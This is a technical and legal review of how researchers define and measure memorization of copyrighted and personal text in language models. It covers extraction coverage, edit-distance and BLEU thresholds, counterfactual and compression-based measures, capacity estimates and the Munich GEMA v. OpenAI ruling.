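*Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, by Liu and colleagues, is better known for reporting that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 can reproduce up to 85–90% of a copyrighted book despite their safeguards, with unbroken runs of more than 460 words. Cooper and colleagues list it among the studies that base claims of extraction on short matches without a matched comparison.

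The percentage comes from a measure called book memorization coverage, or bmc@5. The researchers divided each book into passages of 300 to 500 words and collected 100 outputs for each passage. Coverage is the share of the book's words that fall within a run of at least five words matching any of those outputs. Five words are about seven tokens, and OLMo 2 produced many false matches even at ten tokens. Liu and colleagues cite an earlier benchmark, from 2024, that uses a minimum of 160 characters (roughly 27 words), a figure taken from the law.

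Pooling makes coincidences more likely, since each passage has 100 chances to match something anywhere in the book. It can also make the matched text look more continuous than it is. For John Grisham's *The Client*, GPT-4o reached 47% coverage, although no single output matched its own passage for more than 20 words in a row.

The current version of the paper breaks the coverage down by the length of the matching run, for two sets of experiments:

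| Length of run | Share of covered words, 153 book–model pairs | Share of covered words, 90 book–model pairs |
|---|---:|---:|
| 5–9 words | 76.6% | 89.8% |
| 10–19 words | 11.7% | 6.7% |
| 20–49 words | 6.1% | 1.8% |
| 50 words or more | 5.6% | 1.7% |

Average coverage was 48.54% in the larger set and 35.24% in the smaller one. If only runs of at least 20 words counted, which is still more lenient than the 50-token convention, these averages would fall to roughly 6% and 1%. But coverage varied widely between books. GPT-4o covered 91.9% of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline*, and would still cover 68.9% if only runs of at least 50 words counted.

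Leakage from the prompts is harder to assess. The prompts described the passage in question without quoting the books at length, and on average they contained 57% of the passage's names. Liu and colleagues discounted any run of five words that also appeared in the prompt, which catches copied text but misses rearranged text. Suppose a novel contains the sentence "Anna locked the shop and walked home", and the prompt mentions that Anna, having locked up her shop, walks home by the river. A model could produce the novel's seven words by rewording the prompt, and the procedure would count all seven as memorized.

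Liu and colleagues tested whether prompts that shared more with the original passage led to longer matches. Across 73,170 combinations of passage and model, the correlations were all within 0.09 of zero. This is good evidence that leakage from the prompts doesn't explain the long matches, which would be nearly impossible to assemble from a description anyway. It is weaker evidence about matches of five to nine words, because the analysis used only the longest match for each passage.

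The paper also includes two estimates of how much coverage arises by chance. Coverage averaged 0.90% between pairs of unrelated books and 11.10% between a book and the outputs for an unrelated book. The second figure is nearly a third of the 35.24% found in the corresponding experiments. Even that baseline may be too low, because the outputs for an unrelated book were produced without a description of the book they were compared with, so it excludes any overlap that leaked from the description.

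Another control supports the same conclusion. Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment under conditions in which they expected the models to reveal little memorized text, and they describe the outcome as "near-zero extraction". Yet GPT-4o's coverage of Margaret Atwood's *The Handmaid's Tale* was 19.4%, against 72.25% in the main experiment. Their description makes sense if extraction is judged by long runs, because GPT-4o produced none in this control. But by that standard, the 47% for *The Client*, which also lacked long runs, is not strong evidence of extraction either.

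A direct test would apply the entire procedure, including the descriptive prompts, to books published after the models' training ended. The results would show how much of the reported coverage comes from coincidence and leakage combined, which neither of the two chance estimates shows. The long passages are sound evidence that these models have memorized substantial parts of some books, but the error rate of the coverage percentages will be unknown until someone runs that test.

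The difference matters when the study is used in legal arguments. Authors Alliance's *On Memorization* (2026) connects it with *Kadrey v. Meta*, in which the judge found that the authors suing Meta had offered no evidence of harm to the market for their books. Liu and colleagues suggest that users could easily extract substantial portions of a book and that the results could replace the original. Coverage of 85% does not demonstrate this, because the matching fragments are scattered through text a hundred times as long as the book, and a reader would need the book itself to find them and put them in order.

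## Approximate memorization: near copies and paraphrase

The *Harry Potter* text that Llama 3.1 70B generated matched the novel by 99.2%, but an exact-match test over the whole book would find no copy. Even in a 50-token passage, one changed comma is enough to fail an exact test. Definitions of approximate memorization therefore count outputs that fall within a margin of the training text.

Every definition in this family requires two choices. The tester picks a distance, which measures how far an output is from the true continuation, and then a limit on that distance, the tolerance. If g is the output, s the true continuation and ε the tolerance, the passage counts as memorized when

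dist(g, s) ≤ ε

At a tolerance of zero, only the exact text qualifies, so exact extraction is a special case of approximate memorization. Some measures score similarity instead of distance, so their limit is a minimum.

### How the measure changes the verdict

Three measures are common in this research:

- Edit distance, or Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other.
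- ROUGE-L is based on the longest common subsequence, which is the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, even with other words in between. For two texts of equal length, the score is the length of that series divided by the length of the text.
- BLEU, which comes from research on machine translation, looks for short runs of words wherever they occur. It takes the shares of the output's single words, pairs, triples and runs of four that also occur in the original, and combines them as (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^¼. Outputs shorter than the original lose points.

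Suppose the training data contain the sentence "When the rain stopped, the old man walked slowly down to the harbour." One model writes "The old man walked slowly down to the harbour when the rain stopped." Another writes "When the music stopped, the old man walked quickly down to the harbour." Leaving aside capitals and punctuation, the results are:

| Measure and limit | Reordered sentence | Two words replaced |
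|---|---:|---:|
| Edit distance, at most 2 | 8 (no match) | 2 (match) |
| ROUGE-L, above 0.8 | 0.69 (no match) | 0.85 (match) |
| BLEU, above 0.75 | 0.85 (match) | 0.53 (no match) |

The limits for ROUGE-L and BLEU come from published studies, and the limit of two edits is only for illustration. Moving four words to the end takes eight edits, since each word must be deleted and reinserted, but it leaves most short runs intact. Replacing two scattered words takes two edits but breaks seven of the ten four-word runs. None of the three measures considers meaning, so replacing "rain" with "music" counts the same as replacing it with "drizzle".

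The measures disagree less on real outputs. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, tested Llama 2 70B on 6,152 overlapping passages of *Winnie the Pooh*. They could extract 624 exactly, 895 within five edits per 50 tokens, and 1,012 with a BLEU score of at least 0.75. The two approximate measures agreed on 889 passages. BLEU alone caught 123, mostly with changes in formatting, and edit distance alone caught six, some containing the book's made-up words. The researchers read the disputed passages and judged them all to be close copies, so on this book both limits were too strict to catch everything a reader would recognise.

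### Filtering out exact matches

A filter can keep exact copies of training data out of a model's output, but it can't keep out all memorized text. Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues showed this in *Preventing Generation of Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2022) by building such a filter. Before the model adds a token, the filter checks whether that token would complete a run of ten tokens that occurs in the training data. If so, it sets the token's probability to zero, so the model picks another. The researchers stored the runs in a Bloom filter, a compact data structure that never misses a stored run but may occasionally report one that isn't there.

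Changing one token in every ten is enough to pass the filter, so a 50-token continuation can pass with five changes and the other 45 tokens identical to the original. If each token were a word, this copy would score 0.9 on ROUGE-L and 0.76 on BLEU, above both limits in the table.

Ippolito and colleagues tested the filter on GPT-Neo, a family of open models with 125 million to 6 billion weights. They prompted the models with 50 tokens from The Pile and compared the next 50 with the original. The filter made the outputs less similar to the training text, but the average BLEU score was still about 0.6 at every model size. Some outputs remained close copies, with a misspelling, different spacing or "&" in place of "and". Many of the closest were lists of numbers. GitHub's coding assistant Copilot also produced altered copies of public code while its own filter against matching code was on.

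The same study measured how much exact tests miss when there is no filter. Counting every output with a BLEU score above 0.75 as memorized raised the total by up to a factor of two. The researchers chose 0.75 by reading examples and warned that it might overcount as well as undercount. The filter used in their experiments was incomplete because it held only runs that occur at least ten times in The Pile, so a rarer passage could still have appeared word for word.

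Later evidence confirms that exact tests undercount, but it is mixed on how many near copies survive a filter. Chen, Asai and colleagues (2024), in *CopyBench*, applied the same filter to Llama 3 70B and prompted the model with 200-word excerpts from copyrighted novels. The filter cut the share of continuations with a ROUGE-L score above 0.8 from 10.5% to 0.6%, so it removed most of the near copies along with the exact ones. The choice of text may explain the difference from the GPT-Neo tests, which deliberately included many heavily duplicated passages and were not limited to prose.

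### Adding up the near copies

Ippolito and colleagues compared a single greedy output with each original. Cooper and colleagues extend probabilistic extraction to near copies. They define near-verbatim extraction risk as the total probability of every continuation within the tolerance.

Llama 1 13B generates the exact continuation of a passage from *The Great Gatsby* with a probability of 14.3%, and two slightly different versions with probabilities of 14.8% and 6.7%. Together, these three account for 35.8%. A search for more versions within five edits raises the total to at least 71.6%. Counting only exact copies would therefore suggest that the passage leaks about one time in seven, although the model produces an exact or near copy more than two times in three.

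A passage has too many near copies to add up their probabilities directly. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, more than a trillion texts differ from a given 50-token passage in at most two places. A tester can instead estimate the combined probability by sampling the model's output, but this can take many samples. If the combined probability is one in a thousand, the tester needs about 3,000 samples for a 95% chance of seeing even one near copy, and about 100,000 for a reliable estimate.

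Cooper and colleagues use a modified beam search instead:

1. Give the model the opening of the passage and extend it with each of the 40 most probable next tokens.
2. Keep the 20 most probable partial continuations and extend each of them in the same way.
3. Repeat until the continuations are 50 tokens long. After the last step, keep all 800 candidates (20 × 40).
4. Discard the candidates that are more than five edits from the true text and add up the probabilities of the rest.

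The sum is a lower bound because the search may have dropped some near copies, and computing it takes about as much computation as drawing 20 samples. The search works because the model assigns high probability to most tokens in memorized text. For a 50-token continuation to reach a probability of one in a thousand, its token probabilities must have a geometric mean of about 0.87, and it can depart from the model's most likely token at most nine times. Such a continuation is likely to stay among the top 20 candidates throughout the search. In a check on one passage, the bound was 89.4% of an estimate from repeated sampling.

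The researchers ran the method on 10,000 Wikipedia passages from the training data of OLMo 2 32B and counted a passage as extractable if the combined probability was at least one in a thousand. Within five edits, 2.57% of the passages were extractable. For exact matches, the same search gave 1.42%, and calculating each exact probability directly gave 1.61%. The rate within five edits was about 60% above the higher exact figure and more than four times the 0.61% found by the usual greedy test for exact matches.

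The gap between exact and approximate extraction is wider in larger models. Cooper and colleagues divided *The Great Gatsby* into 13,390 passages and looked for those that became extractable only when they allowed five edits. They found 76 in Llama 2 7B and 1,606 in Llama 2 70B. For 1,289 of those 1,606, the sampling method used could not have produced the exact text. In one case the only difference was a space after a dash, and the model produced that version 77.7% of the time. The passages overlap heavily, because a new one starts every 20 characters, so one unusual dash can account for many of them. Still, an exact test would have missed them all, even though a reader would hardly notice the difference.

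### Plot, characters and style

A test that tolerates a few changed tokens still compares wording. A story can also follow a novel's plot without sharing a sentence with it, and Chen and colleagues designed CopyBench to detect this. They took human-written summaries of 118 copyrighted novels from CliffsNotes, a series of study guides, and had GPT-4 list about 20 important events from each. They then gave a model the beginning of a story based on one of the events and asked it to write an original story. A second model checked which of the listed events occurred in the story. They counted a story as event copying if it contained more than five of the events, and as character copying if it named more than three of the novel's characters, not counting those in the prompt.

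| Model | Near-exact text | Events | Characters |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.2% | 2.3% | 4.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 10.5% | 6.9% | 15.6% |
| Llama 3 70B with filter | 0.6% | 7.2% | 15.5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.0% | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.4% | 3.4% | 4.5% |

The filter removed most of the near-exact text but had almost no effect on copied events and characters. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo copied less text than its predecessor but more events and characters. A buyer who compared the two models only by near-exact matches would consider GPT-4 Turbo the safer choice.

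It is less clear whether these results concern anything that copyright protects. Chen and colleagues cite *Nichols v. Universal Pictures*, a 1930 American decision which held that protection cannot stop at the literal text, "else a plagiarist would escape by immaterial variations". The decision also describes how any story can be summarised in increasingly general terms by leaving out incidents. A detailed sequence of events may be protected expression, whereas "an orphan discovers a talent for magic" is an idea that anyone may use. CopyBench counts events without separating protected expression from ideas. Its character test is even further from the legal question, because a shared name doesn't show that the model took the traits that make a character distinctive. The event counts are also noisy. Human annotators who checked a sample confirmed only 68% of the events that the automatic check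 had reported.

Scharrenberg and Sun (2026), in *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models*, go further and try to measure style. Their framework, PSALM, is meant to reflect European Union copyright law. It uses a language model to compare two texts on writing style, narrative voice, characters, plot, scenes and world-building. Four further evaluations check whether a similarity might be lawful or unprotected, for example because it is a parody, a quotation or a stock element of the genre. Each evaluation gives one of five scores between 0 and 1. The researchers set the weights behind the scores by judgement. In the evaluation of writing style, vocabulary and sentence structure each count for 20–25% and tone for about 5%.

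They applied PSALM to Llama 3.2 1B, a small model, before and after further training on about 500 passages by Dutch authors from before 1900, in modern Dutch and English translation. Before this training, the model's output was already somewhat similar in style to the passages. The training increased the similarity on every dimension, and a procedure meant to make the model forget selected works reduced the similarity but did not eliminate it.

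Some of the increase may come from the prompts, which also changed. The original model received abstract themes, while the retrained one received questions from its training, which asked for text in the style of a particular work or author and mentioned characters, settings or events. The legal premise is also open to dispute. EU law protects "the author's own intellectual creation", which Scharrenberg and Sun interpret as including style. For plot and character, their criteria rely heavily on American cases, including *Nichols*. They accept that legal experts still need to check whether the scores correspond to infringement.

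Of these results, the near copies of novels are the clearest cases of copied expression, although *The Great Gatsby* and *Winnie the Pooh* are old enough to be in the public domain. Overlapping events may be expression or ideas, depending on how detailed they are. Scores for writing style mostly measure something that copyright may not protect by itself.

### Why no tolerance settles the legal question

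Lemley and Cooper think the near-verbatim copies that researchers have extracted are similar enough to infringe, because copyright has never required identical duplication. This is a good reason to reject a tolerance of zero, but it doesn't establish what the tolerance should be. American courts differ in how they test for similarity. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, combines an objective comparison with the response of an ordinary observer, and neither part translates into a number of edits. Researchers chose the limits of five edits, 0.75 and 0.8 because those limits worked on the texts they were studying. Chen and colleagues say that nobody should draw legal conclusions from their results.

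A single edit-distance threshold would be hard to defend because the importance of a change depends on what changed. Five altered tokens in a page of fiction make no difference to a reader. One altered digit in a phone number would fall within the same threshold, but the output would no longer reveal the number. Copyright law also allows more copying from a mainly factual work than from a novel, so an output at the same edit distance from its source could infringe the novel but not the factual work.

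A tolerance that is too wide can also bring in text that the model never memorized. At five edits in 50 tokens, Cooper and colleagues found no matches in three chapters of a 2025 book that the Llama models they tested could not have seen. They found five matches in 5,000 Wikipedia pages created after OLMo 2's training data ended, but counted them as real extraction because they traced all five to older text, mostly standard wording that Wikipedia reuses on many pages.

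One of the five was a report on a motor race, which followed a template shared by hundreds of other race reports. In such cases, the model may have learned the template rather than the particular text. *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (Prashanth, Deng and colleagues, 2024) points out that a model can reproduce a passage perfectly without having seen it, by learning a pattern and filling it in. Its examples are repeated phrases and numbered sequences. This can happen more easily when the model is allowed to get a few tokens wrong than when an exact match is required.

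False positives are much harder to rule out at the level of style. Two writers in the same genre may share a narrative perspective, a pace and a set of stock characters without either having read the other. The similarity that PSALM found before the additional training may come from such shared conventions, or the Dutch works may have been in the model's earlier training data.

A matched comparison can show how often a given tolerance produces such false positives, but it can establish only that the model learned from the work. A court would still have to compare the two texts to decide whether an altered version takes too much of the author's expression.

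## Counterfactual and compression-based definitions

Exact and approximate extraction tests examine what a model produces. Counterfactual memorization measures the effect of training on a text, and compression-based definitions measure how much the model shortens the text's description.

### Training with and without the text

The counterfactual idea comes from research on classification, such as labelling photographs. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, considered a training algorithm A, a dataset S and one of its examples i, which consists of an image xᵢ and a label yᵢ. If h is the trained model, the algorithm memorizes the label to the extent

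mem(A, S, i) = Pr[h(xᵢ) = yᵢ after training on S] − Pr[h(xᵢ) = yᵢ after training on S without i]

Both terms are probabilities because training involves chance, for example in the starting weights. Suppose a photograph is labeled "heron". If models get the label right 95% of the time after training on the photograph and 90% of the time without it, they have learned to label it from other herons. If they get it right only 10% of the time without it, they have memorized the label. Feldman suggests a cut-off such as 0.5 for the difference between the two probabilities.

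Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, extended the definition to text:

mem(x) = average of M(x) over models trained with x − average of M(x) over models trained without x

M can be any measure of performance. They used per-token accuracy, the share of the text's tokens that the model ranks first when given all the correct tokens before them.

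Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, calculate that removing one example at a time and retraining would take millions of training runs to produce reasonably precise scores for a dataset of 50,000 images. They instead train each model on a random 70% of the images. Each image is then in some of the subsets and missing from others, so a single collection of models gives a score for every image. For ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, they train 2,000 models.

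Zhang and colleagues trained 400 language models for each of three text datasets. Each model was trained on a random quarter of about 2.1 million documents, so any given document was in the training data of around 100 models and absent from that of the other 300. The researchers could have used fewer models, since separate groups of 96 ranked the documents in much the same order.

Even 96 training runs would be impractical for a frontier model. The models in this study had about 112 million weights each, and Llama 3.1 70B has more than 600 times as many. Substitutes that need less compute are risky. Feldman and Zhang tried retraining only the last layer of an image model, which is much faster, and found that the resulting scores failed completely to identify memorized examples.

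Another obstacle to using the score in court is that it describes a training procedure and a dataset, averaged over many models, rather than the model in dispute. *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that the tester also needs the training data. An extraction test needs only the model and the text.

### A rare text and a famous lyric

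Suppose that a training set contains a post from a family's website, which appears nowhere else, and a page with the lyrics of a famous song, which hundreds of other pages also carry. Testers train models with and without each page and measure per-token accuracy:

| Text | With the page | Without the page | Counterfactual score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Family post | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.55 |
| Famous lyric | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 |

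The lyric has a lower counterfactual memorization score than the family post because models trained without this page learned the song from other pages. But the lyric is much easier to extract. At its accuracy of 0.95, a model ranks the correct token first at 47 or 48 of 50 positions, so greedy decoding may well produce long correct stretches. At the family post's accuracy of 0.60, the model gets only 30 right, and its output will probably diverge from the text within a few words.

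The same reversal appears in real data. Carlini and colleagues found that text is extracted more often the more it is repeated in the training data, but Zhang and colleagues found the opposite for their score. Among roughly 38,000 news documents with at least one near-duplicate, the correlation between the score and the number of near-duplicates was −0.39. Tables, multilingual documents and text in capital letters had some of the highest scores, up to about 0.65, while articles about stock options that all followed one template scored below 0.04. Some texts scored low because they were too hard for even the models trained on them to learn.

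Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*, measured both the counterfactual scores of a set of texts and how closely models reproduced them. They further trained 1,000 copies of GPT-Neo 1.3B, each on a random half of a set of questions and answers. The set included 1,000 unique records and another 100 that each came in five versions differing by about one token. The records with near-duplicates had about a third of the counterfactual score of the unique ones (0.495 against 1.410, measured by the model's prediction error). Yet the models' answers to them were about five times as similar to the originals, with an average BLEU score of 0.363 against 0.070. Even 0.363 is far below the 0.75 that other researchers require for a near copy, so the experiment shows that the two measures can rank texts in opposite orders more clearly than it shows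 a high risk of extraction.

Meeus and colleagues suggest measuring how much every training record influences a text, not only how much the text influences itself. For unique records, the strongest influence was on average nine times the second strongest. For records with near-duplicates, the ratio was only 1.3, which shows that the influence is spread across several records. Measuring every record's influence repairs the definition but requires just as many models.

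A score of 0.05 would be misleading if a defendant offered it as proof that the model had hardly memorized the lyric, because it means only that one page made little difference. The song's owner could ask instead for a comparison between models trained with every copy and models trained with none. If accuracy without any copy were 0.10, the score would be 0.85. The single-page score is still useful in disputes over sources, because it helps show whether the model depended on a particular copy, which extraction cannot show. A developer accused of using a pirated file might welcome a low score for that file.

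The family's score of 0.55 means that most of what the models learned about the post came from that one page, so retraining without the page would undo most of it. An extraction test might find nothing and falsely reassure them. But the score does not show that a stranger could obtain the post from the model. And if the family's address also appeared in fifty online directories, the score for any one listing would probably be low, even though the address would be more exposed.

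### Why learning rare cases can require memorization

Feldman introduced his definition to help explain why successful models memorize. The best image classifiers fit nearly all of their training data, including photographs with wrong labels, even though the traditional view in machine learning was that a model should learn the general pattern and ignore odd examples.

Feldman's explanation depends on the long tail, meaning the many kinds of things that are each rare but together make up a large share of the data. Pictures of birds, for instance, include common species in ordinary poses and a great many unusual species, angles and backgrounds. The argument runs as follows:

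1. In a dataset of n examples, many kinds appear exactly once, and the model often cannot infer the label of such an example from the rest of the data.
2. Some of these single examples belong to kinds with a frequency of about 1 in n. The model is likely to meet that kind again, so memorizing the label will improve its accuracy.
3. Others are freaks or errors that will practically never recur, so memorizing them brings no benefit.
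4. From one example, the learner cannot tell which of the two it has. If it refuses to memorize the useless cases, it also loses the useful ones.

In a simplified model with 50,000 kinds and 50,000 examples, about 17% of the examples are the only one of their kind. Feldman calculates that an algorithm that does not fit these examples would have an error rate about 7 percentage points above the best achievable rate of about 15%.

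Feldman and Zhang tested the idea on ImageNet. About 32% of the training images had a memorization score of at least 0.3. Removing all of them lowered accuracy on new images by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for a random set of the same size. This modest difference is evidence against the view that memorized examples are mostly noise. They also found 1,298 test images for which a single memorized training image made a large difference to accuracy, and in most of these pairs the two images looked alike.

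Differential privacy, a training method that limits how much any one example can affect the model, also limits memorization in Feldman's sense. Feldman cites an experiment in which training with differential privacy reduced accuracy on photographs of house numbers from 92.8% to 82.7%. According to Feldman's theory, accuracy can drop most for groups that are rare in the data.

It is less certain how far the theory applies to language models. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) cites supporting studies of text and images but calls it unclear whether the theory holds for more typical datasets. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) extends the argument by proposing that models can also combine memorized rare examples to handle new cases.

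Feldman's theory concerns labels, which are closer to facts than to wording. If only one web page gives the opening hours of a village museum, a model must memorize the hours to answer questions about them, but it does not need to retain the page's sentences. The theory is therefore a poor defence for a model that can reproduce the text of a novel, and a better objection to a rule that a model may retain nothing specific to a single document. Such a rule would be hardest to reconcile with accuracy when the rare fact is also personal data, such as a small business owner's phone number.

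### The shortest prompt that produces the text

Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression*, looked for a definition that courts could use. They rejected the counterfactual one as "impractical" for that purpose because of the retraining. Their alternative, the adversarial compression ratio, is

ACR = number of tokens in the target text / number of tokens in the shortest prompt that produces it exactly under greedy decoding

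If a 6-token prompt produces a 24-token quotation, the compression ratio is 4. With a threshold of 1, a model counts as having memorized a text if some prompt shorter than the text produces it. The reasoning is that a prompt too short to contain the text cannot have supplied all of it, so the rest must come from the weights. A prompt that tells the model to repeat a sentence does not meet the threshold, because it is longer than the sentence.

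Nobody can try every prompt, so the researchers use an automated search that moves to longer prompts after a failure and shorter ones after a success. If the search misses the shortest prompt that works, the true ratio is higher than the reported one.

In tests on the Pythia models, the search never found a shorter prompt for random strings of tokens or for sentences from Associated Press articles published after the models were trained. With Pythia 1.4B, it found one for almost half of a set of famous quotations. The ratio also registered text that other tests missed. The researchers trained a small model, Phi-1.5, on facts about invented authors and then tried to make it forget some of those facts. After 16 steps, the model could no longer exactly complete any of the answers it was meant to forget, but a considerable share of them still had a ratio above 1.

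Schwarzschild and colleagues hoped to give regulators, model owners and courts a way to measure whether a model contains a particular text. They could have measured compression in bits, using the model's probabilities, but argued that probabilities are easy to manipulate and that counting tokens is more intuitive for people without technical training. This is fairly direct evidence that an expected legal audience affected their choice of measure. However, they did not claim that 1 was the right legal threshold. They wrote that copyright disputes are always subjective and that the threshold can vary with the text.

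In 2026, Cooper and colleagues used Llama 2 13B to apply the method to a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made during that year's NBA Finals. The search found a 22-token prompt for the 23-token remark, a ratio of 1.05. For a famous line from the hockey player Wayne Gretzky, "You miss 100% of the shots you don't take", it found a 14-token prompt for 17 tokens, a ratio of 1.21. Both would count as memorized under the threshold of 1, but the model cannot have memorized Brunson's remark, because Meta released the model three years before he made it.

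This counterexample is narrower than it sounds. Cooper and colleagues relaxed the condition for success because prompts that the published software marked as successful often failed to produce the target when they ran the model. They required a geometric mean probability of at least 0.9 per token, and a 23-token text that only just meets this condition appears in about one run in eleven. The Brunson prompt also contained several words of the remark, and a penalty for such overlap might have pushed the ratio below 1. The result is a single case, so it gives no error rate.

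Still, a threshold of 1 is doubtful in general, because a prompt can have fewer tokens than a sentence and still carry more than enough information to specify it. Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so each token of a freely chosen prompt can carry up to 15 bits, and 22 tokens can carry about 330. Ordinary English is far more predictable. If the model needs 4 bits per token to encode it, a 23-token sentence takes only 92. Random strings are as unpredictable as the prompt can be, so their failure to compress is weak evidence that unmemorized English would also fail. The Associated Press sentences were a better control, but the researchers tested them only on Pythia, not on Phi-1.5 or the Llama model in their other experiments. As with extraction, a matched comparison on the same model would show how high the ratio must be to indicate memorization.

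### Counting memorized bits

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measure compression in bits. A text to which a model gives probability p can be encoded in about −log₂ p bits, so a more probable text has a shorter code. To separate memorization from general ability, they compare the model with a reference model that stands for general knowledge of the language. The *unintended memorization* of a text x is

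H(x | reference) − H(x | reference and model)

where H is the length of the shortest description of x, given what is in the brackets. Nobody can compute the shortest description exactly, so the researchers estimate it from probabilities. If the reference gives a passage a probability of 2⁻²⁰⁰ and the model gives it 2⁻⁶⁰, the model has memorized 200 − 60 = 140 bits of it. If the reference does at least as well as the model, the result is zero.

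Morris and colleagues give the example of a training text that contains the question "what is 2¹⁰⁰?" and its 31-digit answer. A model that can do the arithmetic will produce the digits without having memorized them. A reference model that can also do it will give the digits a high probability too, so the subtraction keeps them from counting as memorization.

Unlike the counterfactual score, this measure applies to one finished model and one text. Morris and colleagues describe counterfactual memorization as a special case, in which the reference is a similar model trained without the text. Both measures share the weakness that their results depend on what the reference model has learned. In their experiments on real text, Morris and colleagues used reference models trained on a larger dataset that included the tested model's training data. If such a reference has also learned the famous lyric,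 it might encode the lyric in 12 bits where the tested model needs 10, so the measured memorization would be 2 bits. A reference that had never seen the song might need 200 bits, which would raise the result to 190. An expert witness could therefore make the same lyric look barely memorized or almost fully memorized by choosing a different reference.

### Where 3.6 bits per parameter comes from

The study's best-known result is an estimate of how much a model can memorize in total. Morris and colleagues trained small models on random tokens, which have no grammar or meaning to learn, so any improvement in prediction had to come from memorization. Each token was one of 2,048 possibilities and so carried 11 bits, and each 64-token sequence carried 704 bits.

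As the dataset grew, the number of memorized bits rose and then levelled off. The researchers took this plateau as the model's capacity. A model with 6.86 million parameters (weights) levelled off at about 25 million bits, or 3.65 bits per parameter. That total is equivalent to some 36,000 sequences. Across 16 model designs, the average was 3.51 bits per parameter when each parameter was stored in 16 bits, and 3.83 when each was stored in 32. The rounded figure of 3.6 is a lower bound on these models' capacity, because training may not find the most efficient way to store the data.

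Other set-ups give different estimates. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) cites an earlier estimate of 2 bits per parameter when models see each fact 1,000 times in training, and 1 bit when they see it 100 times. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.8 bits for another family of small models trained on random data. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) found up to about 2 bits for adapters, which are small sets of extra weights attached to a finished model.

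The figure of 3.6 has nevertheless circulated as a general fact about language models. The study's abstract encourages this by attributing it to "models in the GPT family". The capacity experiments stopped at models of 20 million parameters, but VentureBeat's *How much information do LLMs really memorize?* called the capacity fixed and said the results held for models of up to 1.5 billion. The 1.5-billion-parameter models tested a different prediction, about how easily an observer can tell whether a text was in the training data. The article added that the findings might ease concerns about copyrighted material and predicted that litigants would cite them. The AI litigation blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World repeated the number as a property of large language models in *How courts should treat AI models’ memorization of some content* (2025). Researchers have also stretched such estimates. *Incompressible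 Knowledge Probes* (2026) relies on a range of 2 to 4 bits per parameter in its method for estimating the size of closed commercial models.

Llama 3.1 70B is 3,500 times larger than the largest model in the capacity experiments. It was also trained on real text, most of which appears in training far less often than the random sequences did in those experiments. Nicholas Carlini, who led the early extraction studies, writes in *Privacy, Copyright and Generative Models* that anyone making a legal argument about a model other than GPT-2 should probably study that model.

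Even a correct capacity figure would not show whether a model has memorized a particular work, which is what courts ask. Morris and colleagues mention a Llama model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could memorize about 29 billion bits, or 0.002 bits per training token. Models do not spread their capacity evenly, as the near-complete copy of *1984* in Llama 3.1 70B shows, so a defendant would be wrong to argue from this average that a model cannot store a novel. A claimant could misuse the total just as easily, since 29 billion bits is 3.6 gigabytes, enough for thousands of novels as plain text.

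Morris and colleagues also found that, as a training set grew, their models' extraction rate on training passages fell until it matched the rate on unseen ones. They concluded that the remaining successful extractions came from general ability rather than memorization. This is good evidence about the average passage in their experiments, but they had carefully removed duplicates, so it is little help in judging a famous lyric, which a real training set may contain hundreds of times.

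## Whether a trained model is itself a copy

Definitions of memorization differ most on texts like the nine song lyrics in the Munich case. For a song whose lyrics appear on many websites, the counterfactual score of any one page is close to zero, yet a user might get most of the lyrics from the model just by asking for them. A court deciding whether the model contains the lyrics must therefore adopt some definition of memorization, even if it never names one in its judgment. The same is true of the officials and scholars who have proposed legal tests.

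### Munich: "reproducibly contained"

GEMA sued two companies in the OpenAI group. It argued that the chatbot returned large parts of the memorized lyrics word for word, according to Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025).

According to the law firm Peterka Partners, which cites the court's press release, the court treated nearly identical lyrics, obtained with simple prompts, as evidence that the model had memorized them in its parameters. It then held that this memorization is itself a reproduction under copyright law. The case summary *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* describes the lyrics as "reproducibly contained" in versions 4 and 4o of ChatGPT.

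Showing the lyrics to a user was a further infringement. According to Osborne Clarke's *GEMA vs. OpenAI* (2025), an output infringed if it reproduced essential and original elements of the text. But the copy in the model infringed by itself, so on this reasoning OpenAI would have been liable even if a filter had blocked every lyric, although GEMA would then have struggled to prove that the model held any lyrics.

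European Union law has an exception for text and data mining, which allows people to copy lawfully accessible works to analyse them automatically. *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI* (Meese, 2025) explains that the court applied the exception to the creation of the training dataset but not to the training of the model, so OpenAI could not use it to justify the lyrics in the model's weights.

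The court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics and to stop storing them on any infrastructure in Germany. Bar and Bench, a legal news site that worked from a machine translation of the judgment, reports that the damages were only €4,620.70. It also reports that the court found OpenAI at least negligent because the company had known about the risk of memorization since 2021 or earlier, and that the court refused it a six-month grace period. By 2021, OpenAI had already helped researchers check passages extracted from GPT-2 against the training data. The storage order could cost OpenAI far more than the damages. Nobody can reliably remove a text from a trained model, so OpenAI might have to keep the affected models off German servers.

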